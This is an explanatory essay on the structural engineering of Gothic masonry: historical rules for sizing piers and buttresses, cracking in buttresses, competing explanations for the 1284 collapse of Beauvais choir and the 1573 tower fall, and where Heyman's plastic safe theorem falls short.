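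They used a method that the French engineer Alfred Durand-Claye devised in the nineteenth century. For each joint, it finds every size and position of the thrust at the crown that keeps the force inside the stone and the stress within the stone's strength. The combinations that satisfy all the joints form an area on a graph. This area shrinks as the piers get thinner, and when it becomes a single point the structure is about to fall. The area shrank to a point at a pier thickness of 2.54 metres.

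| Rule | Pier thickness | Thickness ÷ minimum | Weight of wall at collapse ÷ actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derand (and Martínez de Aranda, about 1590) | 2.50 m | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gil | 3.33 m | 1.31 | 7.19 |
| Danyzy | 4.28 m | 1.68 | 18.0 |
| Hernán Ruiz | 4.43 m | 1.74 | 19.6 |
| La Hire | 5.93 m | 2.34 | 33.6 |
| Frézier | 6.69 m | 2.63 | 34.0 |

Derand's rule fails here, though by only 4 centimetres. The test is hard for this rule because it ignores the thickness of the arch and whatever stands on top, and this arch is three times its limit thickness and carries a wall. A Gothic rib vault is far lighter. The test favours Gil's rule, because the structure follows his proportions.

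The rules of La Hire and Amédée-François Frézier, a French military engineer who followed him, gave piers more than twice as thick as necessary. Both men worked from a mechanical theory in which the middle of the arch is a single block that slides down like a wedge between two others without friction. This theory requires piers 4.93 metres thick, almost double the true minimum, and La Hire's rule adds a further margin. The first rules based on mechanics therefore wasted more stone than the masons' rules because the mechanics was wrong, though the error was on the safe side.

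The last column shows that making the piers a third thicker than Derand's raises the wall's collapse weight about eightfold. As with an arch near its limit thickness, a pier just above the minimum is risky, but one 50 percent thicker is very secure.

Tests on real buildings are rarer. In 2011 workers dismantled the chapel of San Antonio at Candás, in northern Spain, because the cliff beneath it was giving way. Suárez (2015), in *Intuición, razón y cálculo en el análisis estructural*, used the chapel's measurements to check its small sixteenth-century rib vault, about 3.6 by 3.9 metres. Gil's formula gives a buttress of 1.05 metres, and the builders had made it 1.16. Suárez then calculated the forces and found that the buttress, with the masonry above it, weighed more than nine times as much as the quarter of the vault it supported, which is close to the usual proportion for such vaults. He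 concluded that the old rules and the modern calculation lead to much the same design.

One chapel is not much evidence. Gaetani and colleagues regard the survival of the rules over centuries as implicit support for them, but note that no statistical survey has confirmed it.

### A buttress is not a solid block

Most calculations of this kind, including the earlier ones here, treat a buttress as one solid piece that tips about its outer edge. Ochsendorf's *Collapse of Masonry Structures* (2002) showed that this overstates the buttress's resistance. Louis Vicat's experiments in 1832 and Jules Dupuit's work in 1870 had already drawn attention to the problem, but engineers then neglected it for more than a century.

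As the thrust pushes the force towards the outer face, the stones near the inner face are no longer pressed together. In a solid block, that part would rise with the rest as the block tipped, and its weight would help hold it down. In masonry, only weak mortar ties these stones to the ones above, so they stay on the ground. Ochsendorf assumed that the stress falls linearly from the outer edge to zero at the crack, and found that the crack runs in a straight line from the outer bottom corner up to some point on the inner face. The triangle of masonry below it does nothing to resist tipping.

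He applied this to a sixteenth-century chapel in Old Goa, India, in a paper in the collection *Edoardo Benvenuto Prize* (2023), edited by Aita, Benvenuto and colleagues. The chapel's vault spans about 9 metres and rests on solid walls 2.7 metres thick and 13.4 metres high. Derand's construction gives almost exactly this thickness for a vault of that shape, but there is no evidence that the builders used it.

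For each metre of its length, the wall weighs 905 kN and the vault adds 64 kN at its inner edge. About the outer corner, these give a stabilising effect of

905 × 1.35 + 64 × 2.7 = 1,395 kN m.

The thrust acts 12.5 metres up, so a solid wall could resist 1,395 / 12.5 = 112 kN. In Ochsendorf's calculation the crack reaches 8.7 metres up the inner face. The triangle below the crack weighs 294 kN, and its weight acts 1.8 metres from the corner, so we subtract 529 kN m from the 1,395. That leaves a resistance of 69 kN, nearly 40 per cent less. The vault's thrust was originally 39 kN, so the margin was 1.8, compared with 2.9 by the solid-block method.

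Model tests show a smaller loss, of 20 to 30 per cent according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Ochsendorf, Hernando and Huerta (2004), in *Collapse of Masonry Buttresses*, call the solid-block assumption "clearly unsafe". The assumption matters most for tall, slender buttresses. *Limit equilibrium analysis of masonry buttresses and towers* finds that these pivot about a bottom corner when they collapse, while stockier ones may shear instead.

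The made-up buttress from the earlier sections is an unfavourable case because nothing rests on top of it. If it were a solid block, it could resist 500 kN, well above the thrust of 340 kN. In Ochsendorf's equations, the crack runs the full height and the resistance drops to about 170 kN, so a real buttress of this shape would fall. To stand, it would have to be about 8.6 metres deep, compared with just under 5 in the solid-block calculation. Weight on top, such as a pinnacle, would help by pressing the stones together.

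This doesn't contradict the safe theorem, which requires forces that every stone can pass on to the next. When we check a buttress with a line of thrust alone, we treat each horizontal course as a single stone, but a real course may have 10 or 20 stones side by side.

The crack's height grows in proportion to the buttress, so the crack reduces the resistance by the same percentage at any size. The masons' rules can still be fixed fractions, but those fractions have to be larger than a solid-block calculation suggests.

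### When buttresses lean

The margin shrinks further when the buttresses move. The south wall at Goa has leaned outwards by about 0.4 degrees, or 10 centimetres at the top. The vault has spread and flattened, which raised its thrust from 39 to 41 kN, and the wall's resistance has dropped from 69 to 65 kN, so the margin is 1.6 instead of 1.8. Ochsendorf calculates that if the wall leaned a little over 2 degrees, the thrust and the resistance would both be 52 kN and the vault would collapse. He thinks restorers were probably right to add steel ties.

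He also analysed a flat arch on tall buttresses with roughly the proportions of the Sainte-Chapelle. The buttresses are a third of the span deep and can resist about three times the arch's initial thrust, even when he allows for the crack. But if both lean outwards, then for most arch thicknesses the arch falls before the lean reaches 2 degrees. The buttresses usually survive because the arch no longer pushes on them once it has fallen.

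*The safety of masonry buttresses* (2010) adds another danger, that a buttress may come away from the wall it supports.

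## Why did the choir of Beauvais fall in 1284?

Beauvais is a cathedral city about 60 kilometres north of Paris. In 1225 a fire damaged the choir of its old church, and the bishop, Milon de Nanteuil, decided to replace it with a Gothic one. According to *Cathédrale de Beauvais* (Vernhes, Renault and Zotna, 2024), masons had finished the lower two of its three storeys by the 1250s, and the clergy moved into the completed choir in 1272. Its vaults, 47 or 48 metres above the floor, were the highest in any Gothic church, and some of them collapsed on 29 November 1284.

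### What fell and what stayed up

The choir had a straight part, with three wide bays, and a rounded east end, the apse. The vault webs fell in the straight bays. According to Association Beauvais Cathédrale's *History of Beauvais Cathedral*, flying buttresses twisted and broke, but the apse suffered relatively little. The timber roof stayed up, bridging the gap between the apse and the west end of the choir.

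The masters who repaired the choir put a new pier between each pair of old ones, which turned three bays into six and cut the distance between piers from about 9 metres to 4.5. They also replaced the usual vault, with four webs in each bay, with an older type that had six. They finished around 1340, so the repair took longer than the original construction.

No eyewitness explanation of the collapse survives. Como (2013), in *Gothic Cathedrals*, notes that no account mentions a storm or an earthquake beforehand. Engineers and historians have had to infer the cause from the building, the date and the repair. The date matters most, because the choir stood for twelve years before it fell. The repair is weaker evidence because it reflects what the masters feared, and they may have been wrong.

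### What could take twelve years?

When the masons removed the centring, the vaults stood. A masonry building that stands at first should keep standing unless its loads or shape change, so Heyman looked for a slow change and suggested that the ground had settled. Wet clay under a new building settles over many years, because the weight can compress it only as fast as water escapes from its pores. Heyman thought this typically took a dozen years, and that uneven settlement could have destabilized a soundly designed building.

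The ground at Beauvais doesn't seem to be of that kind. Engineers drilled beside piers in the transept in 2001 and 2021 and found the foundations 6 to 8 metres down, on old river gravel with weathered chalk below. Water moves easily through both. From the stiffness and permeability that Vernhes and colleagues report, we estimate that it would drain from a layer 10 metres thick in about half an hour. For the settlement to take twelve years, the ground would have to be some 200,000 times less permeable. Most of the settlement, probably several centimetres, must have happened while the masons were still building and could correct for it.

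The repair also counts against Heyman's idea. The masters evidently trusted the foundations, because they added a great deal of masonry to the choir without strengthening them. Maury Wolfe and Robert Mark objected in 1976 that the building shows no sign of major uneven settlement. Vernhes and colleagues add that only the straight bays fell, but this is weaker evidence, because settlement throughout the choir could have brought down its weakest part first. None of the boreholes went through the ground under the fallen bays, so there could be a pocket of bad soil there, but there is no evidence of one.

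The mortar could also have compressed slowly. Viollet-le-Duc noticed that slender shafts, each cut from a single stone, stood beside the upper part of each pier. They helped to support a heavy block and a statue between the lower and upper flyers. The pier was built of many courses with mortar between them. As the mortar compressed, the pier grew shorter but the shafts did not, so the shafts carried more and more of the weight. He thought the shafts eventually broke, the masonry above them tilted, and the flyers and the vault fell.

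This could have put the shafts under very high stress. Como estimates that the upper pier carried about 143 tonnes, which gives an average stress of 1.1 N/mm². He puts the original stiffness of the masonry at 5,000 to 10,000 N/mm² and assumes that creep could reduce it to a quarter of that. The pier would then shorten by a further 0.03 to 0.07 per cent. Marble is about ten times as stiff as fresh masonry at the lower end of that range, so a marble shaft forced to shorten by the same amount would be under a stress of 17 to 34 N/mm². A slender shaft might well buckle before reaching that stress.

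There are two objections to Viollet-le-Duc's explanation. Wolfe and Mark argued that if the shafts had been to blame, the masters would have needed to repair only the shafts, according to *Analysis and Design of Various Medieval Vaulting Technologies*, a 2009 report by Peterman, an engineering student. But the masters may not have known what had failed, in which case it would have been sensible to strengthen everything. Como objects that the shafts on the outer side carried no load, because he calculates that the combined weight at the top of the pier acted 17 centimetres to the choir side of its centre. But his calculation leaves out the shortening of the pier, which Viollet-le-Duc's explanation depends on.

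### Did the piers buckle?

Como (2009), in *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284*, agrees that the mortar crept but thinks the piers gave way. A tall pier bows slightly if its load is off-centre. The bow moves the middle of the pier further from the line of the load, which makes the pier bow more. This soon stops if the pier is stiff enough, but if creep makes it less stiff, the bow may grow until the pier folds.

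The piers at Beauvais are good candidates for failure by creep. They rise about 41 metres from the floor to the foot of the high vault. Como gives the lower part a diameter of 1.6 metres and the upper part 1.25 metres, with the upper part set off-centre on the lower. He modelled one pier on a computer, assuming that the masonry could not resist tension, and imitated creep by rerunning the model as he reduced the stiffness from 10,000 to 2,100 N/mm². At the original stiffness, the pier could carry much more than its actual load, but once the stiffness had dropped enough, it was likely to fail under that load.

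The result depends on how much the mortar crept, and Como bases the factor of four on general knowledge of old mortars. If the masonry started at 10,000 N/mm² and lost only half its stiffness, the pier would probably have stood. Buckling is also hard to reconcile with what survived. A buckled pier should bring down the wall above it, which supports the roof, yet the roof survived. Timber framing can bridge a gap, so the roof could have survived the loss of a pier or two. But the masters set their new piers between the original ones, which suggests that much of the original piers was fit to keep.

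### Could the wind have done it?

Wind could explain the twelve-year delay without any slow change in the building, because a strong enough gale might not have come sooner. Wolfe and Mark tested this with a photoelastic model, a cross-section of the building in clear plastic. They loaded the plastic in proportion to the real forces and viewed it in polarised light, where bands of colour show the stresses. The test suggested that a strong wind would bend the intermediate piers enough to crack them. These are the uprights that stand between the choir wall and the outer buttresses and divide the flyers into two spans. Wolfe and Mark concluded that winds from alternate sides had opened cracks until the structure gave way.

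The repair fits this explanation quite well, because halving the distance between piers roughly halves the wind load on each line of buttresses. Peterman adds that a six-part vault is lighter than a four-part one over the same area, and so pushes less on the buttresses. But it produces about 50 per cent more thrust along the length of the church, which also requires more support.

However, plastic can resist tension and masonry can't. A photoelastic model can show where masonry would first crack, but cracked masonry often stays standing. Repeated gales might loosen the mortar in a crack each time it opened, which would help explain the delay, but the model could not test that.

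A wind strong enough to overturn the choir's whole cross-section would have been exceptional. Como calculates that Amiens cathedral, whose vaults are 42 metres high, would fall in a wind of 146 kilometres per hour, measured 10 metres above the ground. If its vaults were raised to 48 metres, the height of those at Beauvais, and nothing else changed, that speed would drop to roughly 137. Such a storm ought to have damaged much of the town, but no record of one survives. Association Beauvais Cathédrale still thinks a storm is likely, because the choir stands higher than the neighbouring plateau.

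A weaker wind could do more damage if its gusts matched the rate at which the structure naturally sways. An engineering report of 1987 proposed this for the flyers and buttresses, particularly around one pier, and the historian Stephen Murray took up the idea. It would explain why the damage was local, but the 1284 choir no longer exists, so nobody can measure how it swayed.

### Was the design sound?

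Heyman looked for an outside cause because he had found that the choir was stable. He had analysed it with plastic theory and found a set of forces that satisfied the safe theorem. Quintas (1995), in *A Study Of Structural Behaviour Of Beauvais Cathedral*, questions how much this proves. Quintas treats the vault as a membrane, a thin skin that carries forces only along its own surface, and supposes that it rests on the transverse arches as well as on the diagonal ribs. Under these assumptions, the transverse arches could not carry the load the vault put on them.

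Under the theorem this does not matter, because the choir could settle into the state that Heyman found. Quintas suggests that part of the choir became unstable before it got there, somewhere between normal service and the limit that Heyman analysed. That is a reasonable concern for such a slender building. But an overloaded arch should have failed soon after the masons removed the centring, so the explanation is incomplete without something that shifted the forces twelve years later.

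Vernhes and colleagues blame the collapse on a decision made halfway through construction. In the 1250s, when the lower two storeys were already standing, Bishop Guillaume de Grès apparently had the upper windows and vaults raised by about 5 metres. An old flyer on the north side of the choir provides some evidence of a lower plan. It now supports nothing and slopes up towards a point only about 40 metres high. The change may have been symbolic. Association Beauvais Cathédrale notes that the finished choir is as high as it is wide, 144 royal feet, and that 144 is also the measure of the heavenly city in the Book of Revelation.

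On this account, the parts already built were too slight for the new height, and the upper structure was too flexible. The vault pushed it outwards in small, permanent movements. After some years the voussoirs in the ribs no longer pressed together hard enough, and the webs fell.

A rough calculation supports the point about flexibility. By Como's measurements, the upper part of each pier is 18 metres long. If all 5 extra metres went into it, the masters had originally planned 13. A sideways push at the top of an upright bends it in proportion to the cube of its length, so at the same thickness the taller version bends (18/13)³ = 2.7 times as far. It also buckles under (13/18)² = 0.52 of the load. Adding 5 metres to reach a height of 48 could therefore have halved the margin against buckling in the part of the building that failed.

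Vernhes and colleagues infer their explanation from the repair, which stiffened the upper parts, without calculating the forces. The idea is also old. Rodríguez Elizalde (2025) reports in *Beauvais Cathedral*, a survey of the theories, that Léon Benouville blamed careless work and badly conceived changes to a sound design in 1891. Robert Branner suggested in 1962 that the bays were too wide and the piers too thin, and Murray has pointed to uneven construction during financial crises. In an animated reconstruction, Murray and Zhang also attribute the collapse to underlying features of the design.

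### Did the builders push a rule too far?

A common explanation is that Beauvais fell because its builders took the Gothic system past its limit. Rodríguez Elizalde writes that the cathedral had "reached too high, too fast". Whether the collapse is evidence against the masons' rules depends on whether the builders kept the shape of earlier churches. If they only enlarged a proven shape, the collapse shows that proportional rules stop working at some size, as Galileo argued. If they changed the shape, the earlier churches could not show whether the new one would stand.

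Crushing, the danger that Galileo's argument predicts, is unlikely to have caused the collapse. Huerta gives an average stress of 1.3 N/mm² in the main piers, far below the strength of sandstone, but the masons mostly used a hard local chalk, and chalk is usually weaker. The load was also off-centre, which by Como's figures gives a stress of about 2.4 N/mm² at the inner edge of the upper pier. Even if the chalk crushed at only 6 N/mm², that stress would have been 40 per cent of its strength.

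Comparing Beauvais with Amiens, a cathedral begun only a few years earlier and still standing, shows how the shape changed. The dimensions and loads come from Como, and the diameters exclude attached shafts.

| | Amiens | Beauvais before 1284 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the vault | 42 m | 48 m |
| Distance between pier centres, across the church | about 15 m | about 15 m |
| Distance between piers, along the church | 7.5 m | 9 m |
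| Diameter of pier, lower part | 1.8 m | 1.6 m |
| Diameter of pier, upper part | 1.5 m | 1.25 m |
| Vault's weight on each pier | 408 kN | 569 kN |
| Vault's thrust at each pier | 162 kN | 186 kN |

If Amiens had been scaled up exactly to a height of 48 metres, it would have been 17 metres wide between the pier centres, with piers 2.1 metres thick at the bottom and 1.7 at the top. Beauvais kept about the same width as Amiens, though Murray, in *Saint-Pierre de Beauvais*, calls it unusually broad. Its builders made the piers taller, thinner and further apart, so each carried more vault.

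The effect on buckling is large because a pier's resistance depends heavily on its thickness. If the stone and mortar were equally stiff, the Beauvais piers would buckle at 37 to 48 per cent of the load that the Amiens piers could bear. An exact enlargement of Amiens could have carried 31 per cent more load but would have had to carry 49 per cent more, so its safety margin would have shrunk by about an eighth. Most of the loss of safety at Beauvais therefore came from the change of shape, and very little from the increase in size.

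Beauvais had thinner piers and wider bays than Amiens, so the success of Amiens was no assurance that Beauvais would stand. Its fall therefore does not refute the practice of copying proportions that had stood. The lower piers were also already in place when the bishop raised the vaults, and the masters could not thicken them in proportion without taking down what they had built.

We cannot say that the builders broke a rule, because no structural rule from their time survives. The later rules would not necessarily have stopped them. The German booklets and Derand's construction give the same buttress for a vault at 43 metres as for one at 48, so a master could raise the vault by 5 metres and still be following them. Lechler did advise a height of no more than three times the span, and Beauvais comes to about 3.6 times. But Amiens also exceeds his limit, at 3.3 times, and has stood for nearly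 eight centuries, so the limit does not distinguish between the two churches.

A choir of this height could stand. The apse, with its closely spaced piers, survived the collapse at full height, and the rebuilt choir is as high as the first one. The sixteenth-century transept reaches 48.5 metres. But the cathedral still needs reinforcement. In the 1960s, restorers removed its iron tie rods, which they thought ugly and unnecessary. About twenty years later cracks appeared in the transept, and engineers had to add timber shoring in the 1990s and put the metal back.

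The best-supported explanation is that the change of plan left the choir too slender, and it slowly deformed as its mortar crept. Wind may have caused the final collapse. A fault in the ground is the least likely cause. If this explanation is right, the rules were incomplete, since the surviving ones cover neither the slenderness of piers nor the slow yielding of mortar. If a freak gale instead brought down an otherwise adequate choir, the collapse would be weaker evidence about the design, but builders who judged a shape by a dozen quiet years would still have trusted it too soon.

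### The tower of 1573

In 1499, before resuming work on the unfinished church at Beauvais, the clergy spent 23 days digging test pits to check the ground. Some of the pits were 19 metres deep, and they uncovered part of the old foundations. Masons built the transept between 1500 and about 1550. The clergy then chose to raise a tower over the crossing instead of building the nave.

Association Beauvais Cathédrale's *The lantern tower of Beauvais Cathedral* describes how masons and carpenters submitted rival models for the tower, and how the clergy chose a stone tower with a timber spire in 1546. Experts examined the four crossing piers several times and approved them. The tower, finished in 1569, had three storeys of stone and glass, and its spire reached about 150 metres. Vernhes and colleagues put the total weight, including the four piers, at about 10,000 tonnes, and the load at the foot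 of each pier at three times what it is today.

The choir supported the crossing on the east, and the arms of the transept supported it on the north and south. The nave was missing, so nothing braced the crossing on the west. The arches and vaults pushed the two western piers outwards, and the piers slowly leaned.

The tower's collapse, unlike the choir's, came after plenty of warning. Experts measured the lean, blamed it on a lack of buttressing, and recommended building two bays of the nave quickly, with temporary shoring in the meantime. The clergy hired workers too late. Fragments of stone were falling by 29 April 1573, and the next day, Ascension Day, the western piers gave way minutes after a procession had left the church. The three people still inside survived. Vernhes and colleagues give a slightly different sequence, in which one support fell that day and the other three held until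 16 August, when the tower came down.

The ground probably played a secondary part this time. Surveyors in the 1970s and 1980s found the piers displaced by up to 35 centimetres at a height of 40 metres. If the whole load on a foundation 5 metres wide sits 35 centimetres off-centre, the pressure rises by about 42 per cent at one edge and falls equally at the other. The soil then sinks more on the heavily loaded side, which makes the pier lean further. Vernhes and colleagues think this may have hastened the fall, but attribute the fall itself to the weight of the tower and the missing support. Heyman proposed that the piers had punched 20 to 30 centimetres into the ground, but no survey has found the differences in level between their bases that this should have left.

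## Where does the plastic theory itself fall short?

Heyman's analysis showed that the choir of Beauvais could stand, but it fell. An editors' note in the same journal issue as his 2018 paper credits him with closing the debates about how Gothic vaults behave, which had run since the mid-nineteenth century. He settled one of them by showing that a building with the right shape will stand as long as its stones do not crush, slide or pull on one another. In this respect he vindicated the masons, since a rule that fixes the shape can be a good rule.

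Heyman did not show that any particular rule was right. Derand's construction gave piers slightly too thin for the heavy arch that Aita, Barsotti and Bennati tested. The theory also sets only a minimum size. If the buttresses at Milan were deep enough at 6 braccia, they would also have been deep enough at the 12 that Mignot seems to have wanted, so the theory cannot explain why either side picked its number.

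The plastic theory also does not explain how masons found their proportions, a question that requires historical evidence. Mark and Clark (1984) compared patterns of buttressing and concluded that builders used the cathedrals themselves as models, changed the design when problems appeared, and passed the news quickly from one site to another. Heyman's theorem does not depend on whether that conclusion is correct.

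The theorem has weaknesses of its own, and most of them involve friction.

### Why is sliding different?

We proved the safe theorem by imagining a small movement and adding up the work that the forces do. When an arch folds, the forces along our line of thrust push the stones apart or do no work, so the weights can't supply the energy for a collapse. This argument fails when stones slide.

Suppose that, in the set of forces we have found, two stones press together with 100 kN and friction between them resists a sideways push of 40 kN. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the joint could resist 50 kN, so it looks safe. If one stone slides 2 millimetres along the other while all the other joints stay closed, friction opposes the movement and does −80 joules of work. The total work must be zero, so the weights do +80 joules, which means that sliding lowers the building's centre of gravity.

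Whether the stone slides depends on how much energy friction actually absorbs. If a pier has settled and the actual force pressing on the joint is only 60 kN, friction cannot exceed 30 kN and absorbs only 60 joules over the same 2 millimetres, so the stone slides even though we found a balanced set of forces.

The theorem would still hold if the stones also moved apart by 1 millimetre for every 2 millimetres they slid. The 100 kN push would then do 100 joules of positive work, more than offsetting the −80 joules. Engineers call this requirement normality. On a graph of the sideways force against the pressing force, a straight line marks the limit of friction, and the movement of a joint that gives way, plotted on the same axes, must be at right angles to that line. A hinge meets the equivalent requirement, because the joint opens as it turns.

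Katalin Bagi, in *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails* (2014), credits D. C. Drucker with showing in 1954 that friction breaks the requirement. Rough stones ride up over each other slightly as they slide, but usually much less than the theorem needs.

Once stones can slide, safety may depend on the actual forces in the building. Trentadue, De Tommasi and Marasciuolo (2025), in *A new approach to the limit analysis of masonry structures*, point out that the collapse load then depends on the history of loading, which puts it beyond standard limit analysis. According to *Frictional Sliding in Limit State Analysis Codes of Masonry Arches*, a diploma thesis from Budapest, the engineering program Archie-M leaves out sliding, while LimitState:RING includes it but assumes normality. A third program, 3DEC, lets the stones slide without moving apart, but it has to model every block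 separately.

A plain arch under its own weight has some margin against sliding. Cocchetti and Rizzi (2025), in *Self-standing bearing capacity of symmetric circular masonry arches at finite friction*, worked out which combinations of thickness and friction allow a circular arch to stand. By their equations, a semicircular arch at its limit thickness needs a friction coefficient of about 0.4, and engineers usually assume 0.5 for masonry.

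### The boy on the bench

Heyman assumed that stones do not slide, and engineers took the theorem to be reliable whenever that was true. Bagi found that it can fail even then. In one of her examples, which came from Péter Várkonyi, a rigid figure of a boy sits on a brick-shaped bench, with his lower legs hanging against the front of the bench without reaching the ground. He wears a backpack so heavy that the combined weight acts behind the back edge of the bench, so he will obviously tip over backwards.

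Yet the forces on the boy can balance. Suppose the seat is 40 centimetres deep, he and his backpack weigh 600 newtons, and their weight acts 5 centimetres behind the back edge. His calves touch the bench 10 centimetres below the seat. The forces balance if the bench pushes his calves forwards with 340 newtons and friction there pulls them down with 160, while at the back edge the seat pushes him up with 760 newtons and friction pushes him backwards with 340.

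These forces cancel, and so do their turning effects about the back edge. His weight and the push on his calves tip him backwards with 30 and 34 newton-metres, and the friction holding his calves down opposes them with 64. Both contacts are in compression, and neither needs a friction coefficient above 0.5.

These forces could exist only if something squeezed his calves against the bench, and nothing does. When he tips, his calves swing forwards and upwards, away from the bench. The imagined friction pulls down on them as they rise, so it does negative work, which outweighs the positive work of the push. The weight can therefore do positive work, and he falls. No surfaces slide against each other, because his calves leave the bench as soon as he moves.

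Bagi also describes an arch of five stones in which the keystone meets its neighbours on stepped faces. Although a balanced set of forces exists, the arch collapses as the two bottom stones turn outwards, the stones beside the keystone turn the opposite way, and the keystone drops straight down. Even an inexperienced engineer could tell that these structures will fall, but Bagi worries that a similar arrangement might be hidden inside a complicated building, where a computer program based on the theorem would classify it as safe.

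A balanced state can also be unstable. A pyramid standing on its tip is in balance if the ground pushes straight up through the tip, but the slightest disturbance topples it.

Bagi therefore restates the theorem with two restrictions. Suppose the blocks are rigid and unbreakable, and the joints can carry any amount of friction but no tension. If we can find forces that balance the loads, and if every folding movement opens at least one joint at the point where our force crosses it, the structure will not collapse by folding. In folding, joints may open or turn, but the stones do not slide past each other. The theorem does not rule out collapses that involve sliding, such as the boy's.

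The condition about opening joints excludes the pyramid, which can turn on its tip without opening the joint there. An arch thicker than the minimum it needs to stand meets the condition, because we can draw a line of thrust that doesn't touch any edge.

Bagi gives a stronger version that also covers sideways movements, for structures that can balance without any friction. It applies to few Gothic buildings. A semicircular arch, for example, usually rests on level joints at its feet, where only friction or the masonry behind can stop the thrust from pushing the feet outwards.

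Most voussoirs have plain, flat joints, so Bagi's examples probably matter more for unusual details than for ordinary vaults. In *Coupled Rigid-Block Analysis*, Iannuzzo (2022) reports the same kind of error in a computer method that considers only forces. The method misjudges stability when the joints have complicated shapes, and the remedy is to calculate the possible movements together with the forces.

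### A line that picks up the wrong weight

An engineer can also get an unsafe answer from a careless drawing. In Nanayakkara's example, a block 3 units wide and 5 tall, weighing 15, stands on a block 5 wide and 5 tall, weighing 25, with their left sides flush. A force pushes the upper block to the right at its top left corner. The upper block tips about its lower right corner when the push times 5 equals 15 times 1.5, which is a push of 4.5.

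In the usual drawing, the line of thrust stays inside the blocks until the push reaches 7, more than 50% higher. The drawing adds each block's weight where the line crosses the vertical through the middle of that block, which bends the line downwards. But the line crosses the lower block's vertical while it is still inside the upper block, so the lower block's weight is added there, as though the upper block were lifting the lower one. An uncracked buttress looks too strong for the same reason.

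Heyman later acknowledged that his early work had unintentionally treated an arch as if masons had cut it into vertical strips. This barely matters for a semicircular arch, whose minimum thickness is 10.75 per cent of the radius with real joints and 10.6 per cent with vertical ones. But for a flat arch of five stones on two columns, the usual thrust line is far too cautious. It gives a collapse load of 9.9 kN at the centre, when the arch can carry 45.1 kN.

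In these cases the drawing does not show forces that the joints could pass on, so the theorem itself is not at fault. To fix this, Nanayakkara draws a network of forces that carries each stone's weight within that stone, and allows tension inside the stones but not across the joints.

### Sliding, crushing and sagging

Boothby and Coronelli argue that sliding is too common in real masonry to rule out by assumption. Their 1965 photographs of Milan Cathedral show stones that slipped in two arches between piers and a voussoir that slipped in a diagonal rib, partly because the supports had given way. One of those two arches had also broken at its base through both hinging and shear. A flat arch cannot fold, so it can fail only by sliding.

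A wall above an arch also makes sliding more likely. When the supports spread, the wall keeps pressing on the arch's back, and the upper part of the arch may drop between the two sides, much like the sliding wedge La Hire imagined. Boothby and Coronelli say nobody has fully explained this yet. Many tests of spreading supports used arches with nothing on top, which encouraged the view that arches only fold.

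They also disagree with Heyman about the crushed stone at Milan and Reims. He thought chipping at the points of highest pressure was no sign of general danger. They think it may be, because a hinge can turn freely only while the stone at its edge stays whole.

The theory also takes a building's shape as given, and shapes change. A sag like the one in the vaults of Beverley Minster does little harm on its own. If a vault rises 5 metres, losing 10 centimetres of that height increases its thrust by about 2 per cent. But Beverley's buttresses have also rotated, and a buttress that leans outwards resists less thrust. Heyman discussed creep, but his method gives no rate for it, so a building that passes the test today might fail it in a hundred years.

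Heyman showed that an arch that has cracked to form three hinges is as stable as it was before. Boothby and Coronelli reply that cracks are rarely harmless, because they can grow and combine with creep and settlement. They point to the church of San Bassiano in Pizzighetone, in northern Italy, where cracks radiate across the vault of the apse. Both views make sense if we separate inactive cracks from active ones. A crack that opened when the centring came out and has not moved since fits Heyman's account, while one that keeps widening means the shape he would analyse is changing.

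Some of the theory's simplifications make its estimates of strength too low, which is safe. In one study of bridges, giving the masonry a tensile strength of 0.5 N/mm² or less doubled the collapse load. In another, internal walls above the arches raised a bridge's collapse load by 21 per cent, from 1,641 to 1,987 kN per metre of width. The method can therefore underestimate the strength of an ordinary bridge, though it can overestimate that of an arch on moving supports.

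### What do plastic models and computers add?

Robert Mark used a clear plastic model for his wind tests on Beauvais and studied other cathedrals in the same way. His *Cathedral of Palma, Majorca, Nave model* shows the main piers in an almost uniform colour under the building's own weight, which means they hardly bend. According to the biographical entry *Mark, Robert*, he concluded that the flying buttresses at Amiens protected the building against wind.

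Models like these indicate where the masonry is likely to crack first, which Heyman's method cannot do. This matters because water and repeated movement can damage an open joint long before the building is in danger of falling. The models can also compare buildings that are both standing. In 1972 Mark compared Chartres with Bourges and suggested that later builders may have followed the wrong one.

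The plastic model resists tension, and its supports do not settle. It shows one possible state of the building, and a cathedral on uneven foundations may be in a very different one.

Ordinary computer analysis, which divides a building into small elastic pieces, has the same weakness. *Reconciling Elastic and Equilibrium Methods for Static Analysis* (Shin, Porst and colleagues, 2016) describes how such programs cannot tell an arch too thin to stand from a stable one when they treat the arch as one continuous piece. One analysis could not show conclusively that the Roman aqueduct at Segovia stands without tension, though it has stood for nearly two thousand years.

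Letting the joints open is not enough to fix this. Shin and colleagues gradually tilted a floor supporting a beam on three columns of equal height but different widths. A commercial program that allowed the joints to open predicted collapse at 3.0 degrees. An analysis of balanced forces gave 19.1 degrees, and the real blocks were still standing at 13.6. In the program, the thinnest column shortened slightly under its load, so the beam lifted off the column at the far end, which then toppled on its own.

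The program had treated the given shape as the shape before loading and then let it settle. When Shin and colleagues treated that shape as the shape after loading, the elastic method also gave 19.1 degrees. They proved that the two methods are equivalent when used in this way.

More elaborate programs can follow a building as it cracks and moves. *A nonlinear approach to the wind strength of Gothic Cathedrals* describes one that allows for large movements and treats masonry as having no tensile strength, and applies it to Notre-Dame in Paris. According to *Structural integrity of Notre Dame Cathedral after the fire of April 15th*, the same model showed that the 2019 fire had considerably reduced the cathedral's resistance to wind.

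Smithsonian Magazine's *Engineer Says Notre-Dame Is Vulnerable to High Winds* reports, citing the engineer Paolo Vannucci, that Notre-Dame could withstand winds of up to 137 miles per hour (220 kilometres per hour) before the fire, but that part of it might fall at 55 miles per hour (89 kilometres per hour) afterwards. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so the damaged church could resist only about a sixth of the force it could before.

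Limit analysis can also give a wind speed for collapse, as Como's work on Amiens shows, but it assumes that the building's shape hardly changes before it falls. A program that models the movement needs more information, including how stiff the masonry is and how it weakens as it cracks. For an old building, most of that is guesswork.

### Does the true state matter?

Heyman replies to the elastic school that the true state of a building, like that of the table on the pavement, cannot be calculated. He also thinks engineers do not need to know it, and he supports this by pointing to the practical questions they have to answer.

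Plastic theory gives the least and greatest thrust a vault could have, but not its actual thrust today. This matters when a cathedral's architect wants to take down a flying buttress and rebuild it, and needs to know how much load the temporary props must carry. For the 2-metre arch in the earlier example, the limits were about 190 and 320 kN per metre of wall. Props that are safe across the whole range will be safe whatever the true thrust is. Gothic vaults are thin, so their range is narrower.

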